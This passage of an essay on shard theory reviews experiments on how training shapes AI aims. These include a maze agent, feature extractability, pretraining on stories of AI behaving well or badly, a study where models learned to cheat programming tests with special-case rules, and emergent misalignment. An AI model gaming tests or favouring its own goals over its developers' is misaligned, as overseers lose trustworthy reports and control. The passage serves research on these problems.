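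Mini and colleagues then tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A prediction based on three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which mattered even after accounting for the number of steps the network would have to take. Cheese that was close in a straight line seems to have attracted the network more, even when walls made the route long. This resembles the shopper who wants sweets once she can see them. The findings were mostly the same in more than a dozen networks trained with the cheese kept in a smaller or larger corner area.

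The experimenters also examined 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16-by-16 grid of activity that roughly maps onto the maze. In 11 of them, the activity was high where the cheese was. To test whether these channels influence the network's choices, the experimenters replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. When the cheese in the other maze was somewhere else, this changed the network's most likely move where the routes split in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent.

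Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network was often enough to steer it to a chosen part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top right. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that Mini and colleagues didn't find.

Another experiment bears on whether desires come in pieces that can weaken one at a time. If they do, that would help to answer Roger's doubts about shards. Mini and colleagues measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference from its activity. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar pattern for the top-right corner made it more likely to go there, and the two edits could be combined without interfering with each other.

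This is weaker evidence for two separate aims than it first appears, because each edit worked in only one direction. Adding the cheese pattern didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner pattern didn't make it avoid the corner. Subtracting the cheese pattern also often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which is different from making it want cheese less. The edits clearly changed where the network represented the cheese, but it's less clear that they changed its attraction to cheese.

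The study supports the idea that reward can build several aims, each stronger in some contexts than in others. It can't test the ordering conjecture, because the network learned about cheese, walls and corners entirely through reinforcement, without first learning by prediction. Mini and colleagues also studied finished networks, so they couldn't tell whether the attraction to the cheese or to the corner came first.

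Turner later explained that he had stopped writing about shard theory because he burned out before getting past the introductory material and felt that many readers hadn't understood it. More theory also seemed less important when he "hadn't even empirically confirmed" some of his basic suspicions. One of these was that real systems develop multiple shards that depend on the situation, and he regards the maze study as later evidence for it. A critic had called shard theory a new name for what many machine learning researchers already assume, that a network is just a set of rough rules. Turner answered that he expects the rules to interlock and gradually build up intelligence. The maze network shows two tendencies side by side, which is compatible with either view.

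### Which features a language model picks up

Language models are closer to the theory because they learn to predict first. A model learns to predict words in a huge amount of text during pretraining, then learns a particular task from a much smaller set of examples during fine-tuning.

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked why a fine-tuned model would rely on a worse feature when it had a better one. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, a model concluded that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Yet researchers could read from the pretrained model's internal activity who was following whom. Word overlap was an imperfect guide even in the fine-tuning data, where 90 per cent of the pairs with the same words were labelled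 "implies" and the other 10 per cent were not.

Lovering and colleagues proposed that two factors affect whether a model relies on the correct feature or a misleading one. The first is extractability, which is how easily a learner can detect a feature from the model's existing representations. They measured it as the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels for that feature given those representations, so an easily detected feature takes few bits. The second is evidence, which is the share of training examples that contain the misleading feature without the correct one.

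The first test used a small network that read sequences of ten numbers. The misleading feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the correct label depended on whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect as a 2, the network learned the right rule even if only one example in 1,000 distinguished the two features. When the label depended on whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept making mistakes even if a large share of the examples distinguished them.

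They then fine-tuned several pretrained models to recognise grammatical English sentences, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the correct feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the misleading one was whether the sentence began with a word like "often". For each pair, they found the smallest share of informative examples that let the model get nearly everything right. The easier the correct feature was to extract compared with the misleading one, the fewer of these examples the model needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, but only −0.50 for GPT-2.

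When the correct feature was easier to extract than the other, models used it even if the training data never distinguished between the two. The order in which a person learned several familiar concepts can't determine which of them gets credit for a friend's smile, but these results suggest that ease of extraction might.

The two-feature calculation for juice suggests how this could work. Each weight there grows in proportion to how active its feature is. Suppose that, instead of both having a value of 1, one feature has a value of 1 and the other 0.5. The first weight then grows twice as fast. A feature's effect on the baby's choice is its weight multiplied by its activity, so the first feature ends up pushing four times as hard:

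(w₁ × 1) / (w₂ × 0.5) = 2 × 2 = 4

Small differences in how strongly a brain represents two things could therefore become large differences in what a person wants.

But a feature that is easy to extract wasn't necessarily learned early. A single word is easier to detect than grammatical agreement, whichever the model learned first. Lovering and colleagues also measured extractability by training the whole model to detect each feature by itself. So part of their result is that when features compete, a model tends to use the ones it learns quickly alone, which is useful but less surprising. They point out that they haven't shown that extractability causes this. To test that, researchers could first train a model on another task that makes one of the features easier to extract.

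*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) comes closer to testing what prediction contributes, because it compares models pretrained on different amounts of text. The models were fine-tuned on sentences that fit a grammatical rule and a superficial one equally well. They learned to represent grammatical features early, but tended to rely on them over superficial ones only after pretraining on abundant text. So a model can have a concept before fine-tuning begins and still rely on something else.

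All these language experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model the correct label for each example. A baby who reaches for juice gets a sip as a reward, but nobody shows her the correct movement.

### The same test with reward

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They took a version of GPT-2 that already wrote film reviews and rewarded it for continuing a review positively or negatively, depending on a feature of the opening text. In one task, each opening began with a score out of 10. They rewarded positive text if the score was above 6 and negative text otherwise, using a second network to judge how positive the text was. The misleading feature was the word "review" next to the score.

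When no training example separated the two features, models scored higher in later tests if the correct feature was the easier one to extract. The harder the correct feature was to extract, the more separating examples the model needed. To do well when the misleading feature appeared alone, it needed such examples to make up 1 per cent of the total in a task based on the words "film" and "movie", 5 per cent in the task with scores, and 50 per cent in a task based on counting spaces. In the easiest task, the model relied on the correct feature without any such examples.

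The results were less clear when the correct feature appeared alone, which had never happened in training. More evidence helped in the task with scores but not reliably in the others. In the task with spaces, a lot of evidence against the misleading feature made the model worse even when both features were present. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned a poor strategy of always writing negative text. When the share of informative examples was high, relatively few examples called for positive text. Cruz and colleagues also left out training runs in which the model failed at the basic task, so the results apply to reinforcement that works fairly well.

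The experiment shows that extractability matters under reinforcement too, at least in a small model with one misleading feature at a time. But the model could use the features only to predict which kind of text would be rewarded. It couldn't make a high score appear in the opening text, so the experiment couldn't test whether it had come to aim for one. Similarly, Sharpe and colleagues' rats used cue A to predict food but wouldn't work to get the cue. To test for something like a desire, experimenters would have to let the model produce the feature itself.

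### Changing what a model reads about AI

More recent experiments change the pretraining text and keep the later training the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model behaves worse because it has read so much about AI systems behaving badly. Turner had discussed this possibility in 2025, calling it "self-fulfilling misalignment".

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each on about 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, which described AI systems choosing either well or badly in difficult situations.

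To measure the effect, they told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and no documents were written for them.

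| Pretraining text | Bad choices in situations like those in the documents | Bad choices in the textbook questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. The effect of the bad examples was small and didn't carry over.

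All four models then went through the same later training, in which they imitated about two million sample conversations and learned from 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. What they had learned by prediction still mattered afterwards. When the instructions also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had read ordinary text made the bad choice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model that had read the good examples.

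The early text didn't always have the expected effect. After the later training, the model that had read the extra bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one that had read ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early experience of bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in later training. That would be a problem for the view that early learning simply persists.

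The good examples did not have to come early either. In one version, Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1 per cent of pretraining, using about a tenth as many as before. After the later training, that model made the bad choice 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the model that had seen the examples throughout. Before the later training, the late examples had the larger effect. These results are consistent with the ordering conjecture, since the examples still came before any training on how to answer, but they do not support the idea that the earliest concepts have a special advantage.

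Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement. Learning from pairs of answers makes the better answer more likely, but the model doesn't try things and get rewarded for them. They also didn't use the kind of reinforcement that now often follows, in which a program checks the model's answers. They didn't have the resources to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance, and a choice between two written options is a weak test of what a model would do if it could act.

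It is hard to draw conclusions about people from this experiment because a language model acts by producing the words it predicts. Learning what an AI assistant would say therefore directly changes what the model says when it plays that part. A girl, by contrast, can learn to predict that her classmates will cheat without starting to cheat herself. The result does resemble Millidge's account of how people learn about justice, in which culture teaches them to approve of justice as it teaches them the concept. But the documents described an assistant and the experimenters then told the model that it was one, whereas a child has to work out which of the people she hears about she ought to resemble.

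### Right answers with the wrong thoughts

If training strengthens the thoughts that came before an action as well as the action itself, a learner could make only good choices in training and still become worse because of what it was thinking when it made them. Researchers can test this prediction about credit assignment in models that write out their reasoning.

At Turner's suggestion, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025). They gave the model programming problems along with tests for the finished program, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing a special rule that returned the wrong answer in that one case.

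The experiment went as follows:

1. The instructions told the model to make sure it passed the tests, even if it had to cheat. It then cheated 28 per cent of the time.
2. The experimenters kept only honest solutions, using another model and their own checks to remove any cheating. This left 146 examples, each with the model's reasoning.
3. They fine-tuned the model on these examples but left out the instructions that had encouraged cheating.
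4. They gave it new problems of the same kind.

After training only on honest solutions, the model cheated more than before. When the experimenters kept the original instructions in the training examples, its cheating fell. The difference seems to come from the reasoning in the examples. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, 32 per cent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 per cent noted that one test was wrong. In one, the model considered adding a special rule for the wrong test, decided to write the correct program first, and did. Without the instructions, the examples made such thoughts look like the normal way to approach a programming problem.

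Azarbal and colleagues also trained other models on the same examples. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But every model cheated more after this training than after training with the original instructions left in. This result makes it less likely that the examples carried a hidden trace that only GPT-4o-mini could pick up.

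Turner called the result a win for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He acknowledged that his prediction had been less precise than the result. Others replied that researchers had worried before 2022 about systems that get rewards for the wrong reasons. One of them thought the more interesting question was how much the path of training affects the outcome.

A more specific objection is that the experiment tests an easier claim than Turner's. Azarbal and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, and the model learned to reproduce the written reasoning as well as the programs. A model rewarded for writing about tests will write about them more. Turner's claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* was about the hidden computation that produces an action. As one commenter pointed out, training pushes a network towards whatever change most easily makes the rewarded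 output more likely, and that change may not strengthen the computation that first produced the output. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help separate the two claims. Azarbal agreed that this would be a very useful test.

The result also raises a question about credit assignment in people. The thought of cheating came before the honest program without leading to it, like the twitch of the foot in Udell's example, but the original instructions prompted the thought often enough for it to matter. Something similar may happen to a boy who is praised for resisting the biscuit tin every afternoon. If praise strengthens everything he was thinking, it strengthens the thought of biscuits too. But the experiment can't show that this happens, because a person's thoughts aren't a text that someone trains him to repeat.

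### When narrow training spreads

In emergent misalignment, a model learns from a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, and then behaves badly on many unrelated subjects. The examples fit a narrow aim, like writing insecure code, but they also fit broader ones, like doing harm, and the model comes to act on some of these aims more than others.

Extractability may explain this. Human writing is full of people who are helpful or malicious in general, so pretraining may make a broad concept of malice easier to use than a concept of harm in only one kind of code. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that the earlier training matters. They recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question before the narrow training, and could predict from it how well or badly the model would answer that question afterwards.

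Zhang and colleagues also varied the schedule of the narrow training, but found no schedule that clearly let the model learn the narrow task equally well without the broad change. This is slight evidence that the path training takes matters less than shard theorists tend to expect, although they tried only one kind of narrow training. They also found that the narrow training shifted the model's activity in partly similar ways on the training examples and on the unrelated questions, which would fit the idea that training strengthened something both have in common.

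It isn't clear how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that it appears in models of different kinds and sizes, and even when fine-tuning changes very little of the model. The paper also says that its cause is disputed, and cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment depends considerably on who or what scores the answers. A common measure also doesn't distinguish bad intentions from a general loss of ability.

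*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives an example of misleading results. A handful of good examples at first seemed to undo a model's misalignment almost at once, as though the model had kept its good behaviour all along. Most of this effect turned out to depend on the length of the answers. Once the good and bad examples had similar lengths, the experimenters could repeatedly switch a model between good and bad behaviour. The paper also reports only limited evidence of a stable change inside the model. Length is very easy for a model to detect, so a model may have learned something much simpler than the experimenter had in mind.

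Changing the pretraining text hasn't prevented emergent misalignment so far. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about well-behaved AI didn't protect a model from it.

These experiments on narrow training fine-tuned models on examples and didn't test reinforcement. They are also a poor guide to how a child first acquires desires, because the models had already been trained on what millions of adults wrote about honesty, harm and blame. If a model that learns to write insecure code becomes malicious in general, this may be because human writing in its training data already linked insecure code with malice. The comparison is better for adults, who already have such concepts. Someone who starts lying at work might come to think of himself as dishonest and lie to his friends as well, but showing this would require evidence from people.

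Testing the ordering conjecture would require much simpler models, trained without human text. Experimenters could train a small network to predict an artificial world containing two kinds of object, such as red cubes and humming spheres. One copy would encounter the cubes first and another the spheres first, and training would continue until both copies could detect the two objects equally easily. The experimenters would then reward each copy only when a cube and a sphere were both present, and afterwards make it choose between them. If the copies chose differently, order itself would matter. If they chose alike, the experimenters could train another pair in which each copy encountered its second object only after the rewards had begun. If only this second pair chose differently, that would mean a concept gains its advantage from being present at the first rewards, rather than from forming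 first.
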